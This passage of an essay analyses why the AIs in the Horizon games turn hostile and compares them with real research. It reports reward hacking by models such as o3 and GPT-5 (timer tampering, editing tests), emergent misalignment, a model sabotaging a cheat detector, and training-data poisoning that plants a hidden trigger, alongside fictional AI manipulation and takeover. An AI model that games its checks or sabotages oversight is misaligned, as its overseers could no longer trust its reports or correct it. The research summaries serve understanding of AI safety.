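If it was a safeguard, only GAIA could lift it, so it was more a habit than a limit. It also did harm, because in August 3020 nobody on Earth knew that GAIA was in trouble or that anything could be done about it. GAIA had to have a helper grown from a single cell and wait for her to grow up. If GAIA had quietly taught a few people in each generation, they could have reached the door of GAIA Prime within days, although they could not have used the override without Sobeck's genes.

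### Blowing up GAIA Prime

GAIA's last defence against an enemy taking over the terraforming system was to overload its own reactor, which it did alone. Nothing suggests that Sobeck's team had planned this, so GAIA probably improvised. The choice is easy to defend because HADES would have wiped out all life if it had won. Without GAIA, the system's functions would keep working uncoordinated and eventually break down, but that would take years.

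The explosion kept HADES from taking over the system, but all nine functions had already escaped. According to Blizzard Watch, the explosion stopped HADES only "for a time", and GAIA seemed to be gone for good. About twenty years later, superstorms were common and more and more plants were becoming toxic.

The blast also scattered hardware that GAIA had used to control the machines' behaviour. A group of hunters from the Banuk tribe found one piece that was still broadcasting a signal, and they kept it in their camp. The signal made nearby machines docile until the device broke.

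The only backups of GAIA that survived Faro's purge were at LATOPOLIS, where Tate had kept them for HADES to attack. Tate had obtained the site by blackmailing Faro, and the purge command never reached it because no signal could get in. A thousand years later, Aloy found two working copies of GAIA there. Water had ruined all the test copies of HADES in the same building.

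## Why do GAIA's subordinate functions turn hostile?

Only two of the nine functions become enemies of humanity. HADES tries to wipe out a healthy biosphere, and HEPHAESTUS builds machines to kill the people who hunt its other machines. MINERVA, AETHER, POSEIDON and DEMETER are frightened or harmless, and players learn almost nothing about how APOLLO, ARTEMIS and ELEUTHIA behaved while they were free. The same signal changed all nine at once, so it can't explain by itself why two became dangerous.

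### What the signal changed

Until 26 August 3020, the functions decided very little. Sobeck's team created them "not as AIs, but as extensions of GAIA's mind", according to Horizon Wiki. HEPHAESTUS could design a machine that cleans rivers, but GAIA decided whether that machine should run from a hunter or fight him.

GAIA was equipped to make such decisions. In GamesRadar's *We chat Horizon Forbidden West story spoilers with writers Ben McCaw*, McCaw describes GAIA as an AI with "an evolving moral and ethical conscience". The subordinate functions didn't need a conscience as long as GAIA made the choices.

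The signal gave each function a mind and ended GAIA's authority over it, but the functions kept their old jobs. According to Horizon Wiki, AIs in the series always seem to want to fulfil the purpose they were made for, and their personalities fit that purpose. So HEPHAESTUS still wanted to make and maintain machines, and it could now do so in ways nobody had planned. Nothing suggests that it also received GAIA's concern for people.

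Nobody in the games explains how a message from space can turn a program into a mind. GAIA calls the signal exceptionally precise and says it would have admired the designer if the purpose had been kinder. MINERVA ran the system's firewall, among other duties, so the signal must have got past the function that should have kept it out. The functions shared GAIA's hardware, which may already have had enough computing power for nine new minds.

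### HADES and the missing sixth version

HADES was originally meant to reverse a restoration only if it failed, then return control to GAIA for another attempt. After the signal, HADES kept only the task of reversal. The biosphere of 3020 had not failed, and HADES did not intend to return control. In *Forbidden West*, it says there will be no version six of the living world.

Travis Tate, who built HADES, would have been particularly appalled by the second change. In his note on the reset, which Horizon Wiki reproduces, he writes that "everything depends on GAIA taking control back". The reset was useful only because GAIA could start again afterwards, and without that step HADES would simply end the world.

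After escaping from GAIA Prime, HADES ended up in the computer core of a wrecked Horus in the jungle, unable to move or act. It broadcast a call for help, and Sylens found it. According to BreezeWiki, HADES questioned him about the tribes and their politics, then had him repair several dozen Focuses and link them into a network. Sylens suggested that HADES pose as the Buried Shadow, the devil of the Carja religion, to win over the losing side of a civil war. Once the cult had its army and network, HADES ordered the cult's commander to seize and kill Sylens. He escaped because he had secretly arranged to listen in.

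A subordinate function can turn hostile without hating anyone. An agent that wants only one outcome has a reason to use people while they help, get rid of them when they might interfere, and stay in existence so it can finish the job. AI safety researchers call aims like these *instrumental*, because they are useful for almost any goal. HADES wants Aloy dead because she can use the master override, and it wants the Spire because the tower can wake the swarm.

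Fans disagree about whether HADES hates anyone. One Horizon Wiki article says it has no real malice and is only doing its job. BreezeWiki calls it malevolent and says the signal filled it with antipathy for life. The games support BreezeWiki. HADES rages when it learns that Aloy has survived, and it mocks her in the sequel when it has nothing to gain. Sylens also tortures it for information by showing it holograms of living things. A program that only had the task of removing life would have no reason to suffer at the sight of a hologram, though it might register one as work still to do.

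HADES's plan may have had a flaw. HADES could wake the buried Scarabs and Khopeshes, but according to BreezeWiki it couldn't restore their biomass conversion on its own, and it never tried to revive a Horus. If the robots the Spire was waking had the same limits, they could have killed many people before their fuel ran out, but they couldn't have consumed the biosphere or replaced their losses. Aloy had no way of knowing this, and waiting to find out would have been too risky.

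### HEPHAESTUS and the hunters

GAIA made its machines flee from hunters but couldn't ask the hunters to stop. According to Horizon Wiki, which cites GAIA's farewell message, high-level directives forbade it to communicate directly with the tribes, so its silence didn't result only from the plan for APOLLO to do the teaching.

HEPHAESTUS saw the hunting as an attack. It first changed the default behaviour of existing machines so that they attacked people on sight. PlayStation Blog's *(Re)building the awe-inspiring machines of Horizon Forbidden West* gives the example of the Snapmaw, a crocodile-like machine that GAIA's system built to purify water and that went feral in the Derangement. HEPHAESTUS then designed machines solely to fight people. When the tribes learned to beat those, it released a second wave, the "Hunter Killers". In notes reproduced on Horizon Wiki, Beta describes an escalation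 in which every success by the hunters brings "bigger, better-armed, deadlier" machines.

HEPHAESTUS needed factories for this, and in *The Frozen Wilds* it has built one, called a Cauldron, inside the facility of CYAN, the AI that keeps the Yellowstone volcano from erupting. CYAN had gone into hibernation during the Faro Plague. According to BreezeWiki's *CYAN (Horizon)*, she received a request for a network connection in 3035 and accepted eagerly, thinking it came from people more advanced than the local tribes. It came from HEPHAESTUS, which flooded her with malicious code, took control of her and built the Cauldron.

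When Aloy arrives five years later, CYAN breaks free long enough to say who is holding her. Further in, according to Horizon Wiki, CYAN reports that HEPHAESTUS is preparing thousands of hostile machines and proposes destroying the Cauldron factory with the unstable parts of the geothermal system beneath it. Aloy tries to override the core, but a power surge throws her back. Ourea, a shaman who had revered CYAN as a spirit, finishes the override and dies. CYAN then destroys the Cauldron, though five bear-like Fireclaws have already escaped.

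HEPHAESTUS had a broader justification for this than revenge for broken machines. According to Horizon Wiki, which cites one of its logs, it concluded that people were a threat to its machines, to plants and animals, and to the biosphere itself. GAIA might have shared that last concern, but HEPHAESTUS acted as if machines were what mattered. To gain factory space, it attacked the AI that was holding back a supervolcano, which a guardian of the biosphere would hardly have done.

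### The functions that hid

In *Forbidden West*, Aloy finds MINERVA in the mountains and, according to Horizon Wiki, persuades it to join the new GAIA. AETHER, the function that looks after the sky, has taken refuge beneath an old aircraft museum. Its arrival set off what Hekarro, a leader of the Tenakth tribe who had captured the museum minutes earlier, took for a vision, which inspired him to seek peace. The Tenakth use the museum as their capital, and they are the only obstacle to Aloy retrieving AETHER.

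POSEIDON has barricaded itself in the ruins of Las Vegas, and DEMETER in Faro's Greenhouse. Horizon Wiki describes the functions Aloy retrieves as "lost and scared" after becoming self-aware. They have no ill will toward people and don't resist when she comes for them.

Besides hiding, DEMETER used its freedom to send out machines that, according to Horizon Wiki, spread modified growths called Adamantine Wreaths in case of a second Faro Plague. This was a reasonable precaution given what HADES was planning. DEMETER also made the strange metal flowers that players find in the first game. CYAN thinks the flowers are an attempt at poetry, and that DEMETER got its taste for poetry from Tanaka Naoto, the scientist who made it.

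These functions may have been harmless partly by luck. The tribes were too few to pollute the air or the oceans, so they gave AETHER and POSEIDON little reason to attack them, whereas hunters destroyed HEPHAESTUS's machines every day. If the Oseram had built a few thousand coal furnaces, AETHER might have become hostile too.

The frightened functions that hid were also dangerous to leave alone, even though they meant no harm. Without GAIA to coordinate them, the weather and the plants got steadily worse, which could have killed everyone. The biosphere began to recover only when the new GAIA took back AETHER, POSEIDON and DEMETER.

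### A small model of HEPHAESTUS

A little arithmetic shows how a machine builder could start killing people without hating them. Suppose HEPHAESTUS has 100 machines in an area where people hunt. If the machines flee, 80 survive the year and nobody dies. If they fight, 95 survive and 10 people die. HEPHAESTUS chooses whichever policy has the higher score:

score = machines kept − *w* × people killed

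Here *w* is the number of machines that HEPHAESTUS would give up to save one human life. Fleeing scores 80 whatever *w* is. Fighting scores 95 − 10*w*, which is less than 80 only if *w* is greater than 1.5.

| Value of *w* | Score for fleeing | Score for fighting | HEPHAESTUS chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 95 | To fight |
| 1 | 80 | 85 | To fight |
| 1.5 | 80 | 80 | Either |
| 2 | 80 | 75 | To flee |
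| 10 | 80 | −5 | To flee |

GAIA supplied *w* and evidently set it high, since it let hunters take machines for centuries. HEPHAESTUS had no *w* of its own, so the value dropped to zero once it was free of GAIA. Fighting then became the better policy, although nobody had changed what HEPHAESTUS thought about machines.

In the model, HEPHAESTUS keeps its original priorities and loses only the part of the calculation that GAIA used to do. Beta, by contrast, calls the war on hunters a "twisted new mission", and Game8 writes of a "warped set of priorities".

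The model also covers the step from defence to culling. If each hunter's death also saves two machines from future hunts, fighting is worth 95 + 20 − 10*w*, and *w* now has to exceed 3.5 before HEPHAESTUS will let its machines flee. With *w* at zero, every killing adds to the score, so HEPHAESTUS has a reason to send machines out to look for people.

Escalation works in a similar way. We can again leave out the later savings and assume that the hunters have improved, so that ordinary fighting machines keep only 85 of the 100 while still killing 10 people. HEPHAESTUS can get back to 95 by building bigger machines that kill 40. At *w* = 0 it will do so, because 95 is more than 85 and the extra 30 deaths carry no weight. Any *w* above one third would have prevented this, so even a machine that cared far too little about people might have stopped at the first stage.

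HEPHAESTUS could also have avoided the war without caring about people at all, if it had counted only the machines doing their intended job of repairing the planet. Suppose 20 of the 95 machines that survive under the fighting policy do nothing but fight. That leaves 75 doing repairs, compared with 80 if they all flee, so HEPHAESTUS would have left the hunters alone even with *w* at zero.

These numbers are invented, and a real planner would face many more choices, but the calculation shows two separate flaws in what HEPHAESTUS valued. HEPHAESTUS gave no weight to human life, and it treated the machines as the purpose of the system when they were only the means.

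### Four possible diagnoses

A function's behaviour has four possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same function. The first two are misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. The third is the *loss of a supervisor*, where a system was safe only because something else checked its decisions, and the checking stopped. The fourth is an *outside attack*, where somebody deliberately changes the system.

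HADES turned hostile mostly because of an outside attack. Its original instructions were sound, since it had reset the planet three times and returned control to GAIA each time. GAIA's oversight alone doesn't explain this record, because Tate had built HADES to overpower GAIA.

Goal misgeneralisation seems a poor explanation for HADES's hostility. HADES had only ever taken over when the biosphere really had failed, so it could have learned to take over every time without anyone noticing. But this assumes that HADES learned its goal from experience, whereas Tate designed its takeover methods himself and used the simulations to discard those that failed, much as programmers test ordinary software. And if HADES had learned the wrong lesson by 2168, it is odd that the lesson took effect on the morning the signal arrived.

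The best explanation for HEPHAESTUS's hostility is the loss of its supervisor, GAIA. Its machines were peaceful while GAIA governed them and turned hostile after GAIA was gone. The Banuk hunters' device, which kept nearby machines docile until it broke, supports this explanation. HEPHAESTUS was also misspecified, since its task set no limit on what it might do to protect machines, but this was harmless for centuries because GAIA provided the missing limit.

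CYAN ran her facility without human supervision and didn't turn on anyone, even after five years as a captive. Unlike HEPHAESTUS, she had some empathy of her own. A system like HEPHAESTUS, which left all such judgement to its supervisor, becomes dangerous when it loses that supervisor.

| Function | Misspecification | Goal misgeneralisation | Loss of a supervisor | Outside attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
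| HADES | Unlikely; the original reset worked | Unlikely; Tate wrote its method | Minor | Main cause |
| HEPHAESTUS | Yes, but harmless under GAIA | Similar in effect | Main cause | Freed it, but didn't choose its aim |
| AETHER, POSEIDON, DEMETER | No sign | No sign | Explains the failing climate | Explains their fear |
| MINERVA | No sign | No sign | Minor | Got past its firewall |
| APOLLO, ARTEMIS, ELEUTHIA | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Freed them too |

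### How Nemesis changes the answer

In the first game, nobody knows where the signal came from. A player who stops after that game could reasonably conclude that a machine with a dangerous job will kill people once it has a mind of its own. PlayStation encourages this reading by describing the freed functions as "chaotic independent AI".

In the sequel, the awakening of HADES turns out to be sabotage. According to Horizon Wiki, some of the Far Zenith colonists near Sirius wanted to upload their minds into machines, and Nemesis was a failed attempt. They locked it away without erasing it, and it spent decades alone with copies of their memories and prejudices. On 13 January 3012 it escaped, took over the colony's systems and destroyed the colony within hours. Thirteen colonists got away. GameSpot stresses that these survivors want a copy of GAIA so they can leave again and make a new home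 where Nemesis won't find them, rather than resettle Earth.

Nemesis picked HADES because HADES already had the means to sterilise a planet. Its signal also carried instructions for getting through the colonists' personal shields. HADES therefore looks much more like a safety mechanism that an enemy captured than one that went wrong. The design still deserves some of the blame, because it let an outside signal take control of HADES.

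The revelation hardly changes the explanation for HEPHAESTUS's hostility, because Nemesis had no use for HEPHAESTUS and woke it by accident. Nobody, including Nemesis, wanted the war on the hunters, which arose from what HEPHAESTUS valued and what it lacked. HEPHAESTUS is therefore a better example than HADES of the problem that AI safety researchers worry about, though HADES is the more frightening villain.

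None of the four diagnoses fits Nemesis very well. Nobody gave it a badly worded goal, and nobody attacked it. It hates its makers because they imprisoned it, and its mind is made from theirs. When one of them, Walter Londra, tried to subdue it, it answered in his own voice, "WALTER. I AM YOU." The second catastrophe thus begins, like Ted Faro's in the first game, with very rich people who left something dangerous running.

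The writers probably had an outside culprit in mind from early on. McCaw told Gizmodo that they already knew the Far Zenith colonists' role in the overall story while they were making the first game, but he didn't say when they thought of Nemesis.

### Boats, coins and keys

Real AI systems pursued the wrong goals long before today's chatbots. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI described a program they had trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, which players collect by hitting targets along the course, and assumed that it would learn to race. Instead, it drove its boat in circles through a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. The boat kept hitting other boats and catching fire, and it never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

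This is misspecification, which researchers also call *specification gaming*. The boat resembles the model's HEPHAESTUS, which kept the number of machines high while the rivers got dirtier.

Goal misgeneralisation took longer to demonstrate because it has to occur even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) used *CoinRun*, a game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When they moved it, the program often ran straight past it to the end of the level, still jumping skilfully over every obstacle. It had learned to go right, which during training looked the same as going for the coin. Putting the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

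Another experiment in the same paper more closely resembles HEPHAESTUS's case. The program earned its reward by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. In training there were many chests and few keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test reversed this, with many keys and few chests, but the program kept collecting keys it could never use. It had come to treat a means as the goal, as HEPHAESTUS does with its machines.

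Also in 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a program to visit coloured spheres in the right order, with an expert to follow. It did well until they replaced the expert with one that took the wrong order. The program had learned to follow its guide rather than to visit the spheres in the right order, so it kept following even though it lost points at every step and could observe the losses.

### What researchers found in 2025 and 2026

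Those programs were too simple to represent what their makers wanted, but more recent ones often do. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reported on OpenAI's model o3. On a set of research tasks where o3 had access to the scoring method, it cheated in about 30 per cent of 128 attempts. In one case it had to make a program run faster and instead tampered with the timer. On a larger set of software tasks, where it mostly didn't have access to the scoring method, it cheated in under 1 per cent of attempts. METR also asked o3 ten times whether this sort of behaviour was what the user had intended, and it answered no every time.

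Cheating is hard to measure when an honest solution is also possible, so *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed that possibility. It altered the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model could then pass only by breaking the instructions, for instance by editing the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 76 per cent of the tasks in one version of the experiment. This shows that models can understand a request and still work for the score, though the cheating in these tasks put nobody in danger.

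Two other experiments more closely resemble the signal of 3020, because a limited change to a working model altered its general behaviour. Betley and colleagues, whose paper on *emergent misalignment* first appeared in February 2025, trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. None of the examples mentioned harming people. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a selected set of these, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the unaltered model never did. Some of the answers said that AIs should enslave humans.

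The researchers then changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security lesson. The code was the same, but the hostility disappeared. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm its user. The paper published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported hostile answers in as many as half of cases for some models.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found in November 2025 that cheating can have the same effect. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and at about the same time began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the program 12 per cent of the time. When the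 researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

HADES changes in a comparable way, from a program with a limited destructive job to a mind that dislikes life itself. Horizon's writers couldn't have known about these results in 2017. The comparison supports the idea that a narrow change can have broad effects, but it is no reason to expect a model whose answers favor AI rule to carry out a twenty-year plan to achieve it.

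Research on real AI models also suggests that outsiders can tamper with them. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, whether it had 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) or 13 billion. When the trigger phrase appeared in a prompt, the model produced gibberish. But making a model produce gibberish is much easier than giving it a lasting desire, and this attack has to happen during training, while Nemesis alters a finished system from near Sirius, 8.6 light years away.

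Some evidence suggests that real AI systems may not fail as HADES does, by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele and colleagues gave models the same problems many times and found that the longer the models reasoned, the less consistent their errors became. A model with a fixed wrong goal should keep making the same mistake. On hard tasks, real models may be more likely to fail erratically, which can still do damage but calls for remedies other than searching for a hidden goal.

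### Written first, altered later

All these comparisons are limited because people wrote GAIA's functions for particular tasks before a signal altered them, whereas developers don't write a modern AI model's goals. They train the model on enormous amounts of text and then reward the behaviour they like. Whatever goals it ends up with are spread over billions of numbers that no one can simply read.

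For this reason, goal misgeneralisation is the diagnosis that fits the game least, although it may matter most for real systems. HADES had written instructions, so anyone can compare them with its behaviour after 3020 and list what changed. The researchers who moved the coin had no such instructions, so they had to put the program in a new situation and watch where it went.

The difference also affects the fix. Aloy uses the master override to return AETHER, POSEIDON and DEMETER to their original code, and she can be confident that this code is harmless because the functions ran on it for centuries. A developer whose model has gone wrong can restore an earlier saved version, but that version also came from training, and the developer knows only how it behaved in the situations someone thought to test.

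## How have writers, critics and researchers read the story?

*Horizon Zero Dawn*'s writers talk about technology in general, reviewers praise the mystery, and scholars mostly discuss ecology. Most of them don't treat the game mainly as a story about AI, and hardly anybody asks why HEPHAESTUS has the goals it does.

### What the writers had in mind

The game's setting came before its plot. VICE's *Assembling Aloy*, a launch interview with John Gonzalez, traces the game to concept art from about six years earlier of a red-haired hunter looking out over a valley. When Gonzalez joined the studio, the hunter still had no story or personality. In Gizmodo's *Writing Horizon Forbidden West Was a Robot Dinosaur-Sized Task*, Ben McCaw says the writers had to work out how a world could contain both large mechanical animals and tribal hunters.

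The writers devised the Faro Plague and Zero Dawn to explain the world of machines that the artists had imagined. They needed an old civilisation that could build such machines, a disaster that erased its knowledge, and something to keep machines running for centuries afterwards. That origin is a reason not to treat every detail of the plague as a considered forecast.

They did want the solution to be believable. Guerrilla consulted anthropologists and drew heavily on two books by Jared Diamond about why societies succeed or fail, *Guns, Germs, and Steel* and *Collapse*. Roboticists at Delft University of Technology advised on the look of the machines, which got an outer skeleton with soft spots for players to shoot at. The plague is harder to believe, since the robots would have to consume even the microbes in the soil.

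Gonzalez's starting points for Aloy were Ellen Ripley in *Alien*, Sarah Connor in *The Terminator* and San in *Princess Mononoke*. *The Terminator* is probably the best-known story about a military AI that turns on humanity, but he mentions it only for its heroine.

Gonzalez joked at launch that a collapse around 2060 might be optimistic. In a December 2021 podcast episode, McCaw discussed whether the team had written the plague and Zero Dawn as something humanity might really face or purely as fiction (PlayStation, 2021). The episode's published summary doesn't include his answer.

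Elsewhere, both writers avoid taking sides for or against technology. Gonzalez told VICE that this "definitely isn't a game that says, 'Technology is bad'". He said that nature in Aloy's world is largely technological, and that this mixture might offer a more hopeful future than the grim recordings from the old world. McCaw called technology a "double-bladed sword" that people can use to destroy life or regrow it.

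McCaw's sword comparison fits Sobeck's green robots and Faro's decision to sell weapons. It fits the swarm less well, because a sword needs someone to wield it, but the Chariot robots became most dangerous when nobody was controlling them.

### Reviews and awards

Reviewers liked the game, which averages 89 out of 100 on the review site Metacritic. Many thought its design was familiar but its world and story were unusually good. Andrew Webster of The Verge said the mystery kept him going through a slow start. Phillip Kollar of Polygon gave the game 9.5 out of 10 and said the plot often surprised him.

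Dan Silver of The Guardian also found the story compelling, but he disliked the amount of exposition and the reliance on audio and text files. That reliance affects how well players understand the disaster, because much of the evidence about the Chariot line, the Turing Act and the master override is in those files. A player who skips them can still finish the game, but may remember only that robots went out of control and a rich man was to blame.

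The game won the Writers Guild of America's award for videogame writing and story prizes at the D.I.C.E. Awards and the Golden Joystick Awards. The British Academy nominated it in eight categories, including narrative, and gave it one award, for original property. These prizes are good evidence that other professionals admired the writing, but they don't show whether the judges found the plague plausible.

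The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction considers the story the game's main strength and calls it "a story about people". It gives the example of a worker who hides diary pages at the office so that some record of the friends made there will survive.

Critics disagree about how comforting the end of the old world is. GamesRadar's *In this time of new beginnings let’s talk about how Horizon Zero* admires humanity for using its last months to prepare a new start instead of trying to survive, and praises the millions who gave up their lives for the future, "whether knowingly or not". This is too generous to the plan, because the civilians in Operation: Enduring Victory didn't choose to sacrifice themselves. They were falsely told that they were holding off the machines until a weapon that would save them was ready.

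Endless Mode's *Horizon Zero Dawn and the Morality of Playing God* focuses on recordings by the project's staff, who are much less sure of themselves. Tom Paech, a zoologist, calls the work horrifying and says the team has no right to guess how to remake life, but he thinks leaving nothing at all would be worse. His support for Zero Dawn is more persuasive than a speech about heroism would be, because he sees what is wrong with the project and still can't find a better option.

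Some readings have changed with the news. SUPERJUMP's *Main Character Syndrome* compares Ted Faro to billionaires who behave as if they were the only real characters in the world. Its writer had first played the game in late 2017, while still believing that the technology industry was doing good. The comparison has the usual weakness of blaming Faro alone, when his customers and the law also made the swarm possible.

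### Can technology repair what technology destroyed?

The most detailed scholarly criticism comes from Megan Condis, who teaches communication studies at Texas Tech University. In *Sorry, Wrong Apocalypse* (2020), Condis reads the backstory as both a celebration of ecomodernism and a warning about it. Ecomodernists want people to use new technology to farm, produce energy and live more intensively on less land, leaving more room for nature.

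Condis begins with Sobeck's green robots, which clean up pollution and stop the warming. They are what critics of ecomodernism call a *techno-fix*, a technical remedy that lets everyone avoid a harder social problem. The robots don't change an economy that rewards whatever makes the most money, so Faro's company turns to weapons once they become more profitable than repairing the climate. Condis concludes that with this "social disease" untreated, someone would inevitably use Sobeck's inventions for destruction.

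The backstory supports most of this argument, but "inevitable" goes too far, since a law against self-copying robots would have been possible even in a market economy. Condis also cites the Jevons paradox, the idea that people may use more of a resource when it becomes cheaper to use. For example, someone whose new car needs half as much fuel may drive further. But nobody in the game consumes more because Sobeck's robots are efficient. Her technology becomes dangerous because people can also use it for war, a problem usually called *dual use*.

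A broader version of the charge is that Zero Dawn may seem naive in letting a more powerful machine repair a disaster that machines caused. Christ and Pop Culture's *Horizon Zero Dawn and the Technology That Enslaves and Saves Us* describes the project as "a technological solution to a technological problem" and notes that Aloy, too, depends on devices from the old world.

Zero Dawn is a poor example of a techno-fix, though. A techno-fix is tempting because it lets people avoid a painful choice, which Zero Dawn doesn't do. Sobeck proposes it only when it is too late for laws, treaties or a change of government to help. The game also gives players reasons to distrust the technology, since GAIA fails three times before the restoration succeeds, and two of its functions later attack the people it raised.

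The charge is more convincing about Aloy's own time. She uses the master override against HADES and rebuilds GAIA to save the failing climate. The tribes supply fighters and friends, but they get no say in what GAIA may do to their planet. By the end of *Forbidden West*, a small group has put a single AI back in charge of the Earth's air, water and soil, largely because they trust its good character.

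In *Beasts of Steel*, an essay on the gaming site Giant Bomb, gamer_152 defends the use of machines more strongly and attacks the idea that people could save the environment by rejecting whatever is artificial. Nothing would live on Aloy's Earth without computing, cloning and robots.

Some of its evidence comes from gameplay. Aloy kills rabbits and robots with the same weapons and carries their remains in the same bags, and the first upgrades to those bags require both wood and metal. Her foster father, Rost, speaks of beasts of "air, water, earth, and steel" as if steel were another habitat.

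Gamer_152 thinks the important distinction is between using technology to sustain life and using it to dominate others. Faro uses it to dominate, as do the Eclipse cultists when they dig up his robots. The essay also points out, as most accounts of the game do not, that Faro became rich by repairing the climate. Those profits let him build the Chariot line, which suggests that any company powerful enough to rescue a planet might also be able to wreck it.

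A reader objected in the comments that profit can't explain why Faro paid for Zero Dawn, because by then there was no future to spend money in. Gamer_152 replied that earlier profits had given Faro control over the resources the project needed. Faro's murder of the Alphas supports this reply, since he could reach their control room only because they depended on him.

The same essay compares Faro's deletion of APOLLO to *security through obscurity*, which means protecting a computer system by hiding its weaknesses instead of fixing them. The Nora do something similar when they forbid people to enter the ruins. The comparison is useful, but Faro's mistake was worse because an engineer who hides a flaw still knows where it is.

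In a comparison with the western *Red Dead Redemption 2*, Morrow (2024) describes the game as a warning about relying too much on technology for military and environmental purposes. The military part of this reading is easier to accept than the environmental part, because automated armies gave the swarm more machines to capture, while the green robots worked and didn't harm anyone.

### Shooting robots as a response to climate change

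Condis's second objection is to the combat, which takes up most of the player's time. Climate change is an example of what the literary scholar Rob Nixon calls *slow violence*, harm that spreads over decades and far from its causes, so people barely recognise it as violence. But a game about fighting needs an enemy the player can hit. According to Condis, the game therefore replaces its critique of capitalism with killer robots, which are more fun to beat up.

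For example, she says that several times in her first playthrough, enemies attacked and drowned out a recording of a scientist trying to save life on Earth.

Andrei Nae makes a related complaint, cited in Frank Bosman and Archibald van Wieringen's *Horizon Zero Dawn and Horizon Forbidden West* (2023), an entry in CDAMM, an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements. He argues that players succeed by behaving like entrepreneurs, spotting opportunities and managing resources, although the story condemns the economy that rewards such behaviour. Gamer_152 similarly criticises the game for making it best to take everything. Plants and animals never run out, and players can't tell which materials they will need later.

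Condis prefers *Heaven's Vault* (2019), in which an archaeologist investigates a drought threatening a system of inhabited moons. She collects words of a dead language instead of weapons, and gradually learns that an ancient starship has been reclaiming the moons' water and air for thousands of years. The game's narrative director, Jon Ingold, told Condis that climate change was an inspiration.

*Heaven's Vault* is a better game about slow violence, but the Faro swarm destroys the world in 15 months, after the characters had already dealt with much of the climate crisis in the 2040s. Other scholars have defended the combat as practice in acting under threat, which stories about helpless survivors don't give their audience. Condis's objection would be fairer if it concerned the years before 2064, when companies bought self-copying weapons and lawmakers measured sentience. Players can read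 about those decisions but can't make them.

The hunting also fits the story better than the critics suggest. HEPHAESTUS arms its machines because people keep killing them for parts, and the player does the same for dozens of hours. This could have made players feel partly responsible for the Derangement, but in the first game the machines come back, and destroying a hundred of them doesn't make HEPHAESTUS build anything more dangerous than it would have anyway.

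Scholars may also have a professional reason for writing mostly about ecology and paying less attention to GAIA's software. O'Krent (2021), in *Welcome to the Field*, argues that ecological criticism gives videogames prestige and helps them gain acceptance as serious art. If so, environmental themes give both designers and academics a respectable reason to care about the game, though that doesn't make the ecological readings wrong.

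### A natural world that machines made

GAIA's name comes from a theory that the scientist James Lovelock developed from the 1960s. He proposed that living things and their surroundings form a single self-regulating system that keeps the Earth fit for life. In the game, software and robots do much of the regulating.

Lauren Woolbright's video essay *Ecofeminism and Gaia Theory in Horizon Zero Dawn* (2018) argues that the game sets nature against technology but also shows that the two are deeply intertwined. Ecofeminists connect the exploitation of nature with the oppression of women, and Woolbright asks whether Aloy's world treats either as it should. Woolbright finds a message of hope in Aloy's combination of violence and care for others.

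As Condis notes, Lovelock later argued in *Novacene* (2019) that AIs would recognise climate change as a threat to their own survival and work with people to keep the planet cool. The Faro swarm is a good fictional counterexample because it illustrates how a machine may have no rule to preserve what it needs to survive. The swarm depends on living things for fuel far more directly than any computer does, yet it eats all of them and then has to shut itself down.

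Several scholars use *posthumanism*, a family of theories that question how separate humans are from animals and machines. Fernández-Caro argues in *Post-Apocalyptic Nonhuman Characters in Horizon* that the game's nonhuman characters partly confirm and partly challenge the usual divide between humans and animals. The people of Aloy's time are also constructed, since a machine grew their ancestors from frozen embryos.

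A conversation between Sobeck and Faro supports this sort of reading. When Faro objects to calling his rogue robots "living", Sobeck says that they copy themselves and consume living matter, which meets one definition of life. But a forest fire also spreads and consumes living matter. Calling the robots alive makes them more frightening without helping to explain why nobody could stop them.

In *Life as We Don't Know It*, Paquet argues that if people want to think of humans, other species and technology as members of one planetary community, they also have to rethink time, which the game presents as both linear and cyclical. HADES's three resets fit the idea of cyclical time well, as does the sun-worshipping Carja tribe's belief that societies rise and fall like the sun. However, a cycle is a poor explanation for the plague because it makes the disaster seem inevitable, when a different design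 for one product might have prevented it.

### The tribes

First Person Scholar's *Technology Worship, Media Archaeology, and Zombie Media in Horizon Zero Dawn* presents the tribes as conscientious consumers who turn every part of a machine into clothes, tools or weapons. It also notes that the game's language often marks the tribes as "savage".

Dia Lacina, a Native American writer, had made a related complaint when the game came out. She objected to some of its terms for the tribes and to its borrowing from Native American cultures for a story with a white heroine. Gonzalez replied that the team had discussed the terms with these concerns in mind and had based the tribes on cultures from many places and periods. The range of sources answers the suggestion that the Nora are a copy of one people, but a word can still offend the people it has hurt.

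Karnadi, who played the game in the first summer of the Covid pandemic, finds its apparently post-racial future naive. The pandemic hit Black and Latino workers in the United States particularly hard because many of them couldn't work from home. Karnadi concludes that a catastrophe reveals existing racism but doesn't cure it.

The plot contains a partial defence. The swarm killed everyone, and the first new humans inherited no property, neighbourhoods or memories that could have preserved the old racial order. But the writers still chose which injustices would return. The new world has a patriarchal empire that enslaves its neighbours, and CDAMM describes the Oseram, a tribe of metalworkers, as treating women like property. If people could reinvent slavery and patriarchy without APOLLO, they could presumably have reinvented racism too.

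### Pharaoh's chariots

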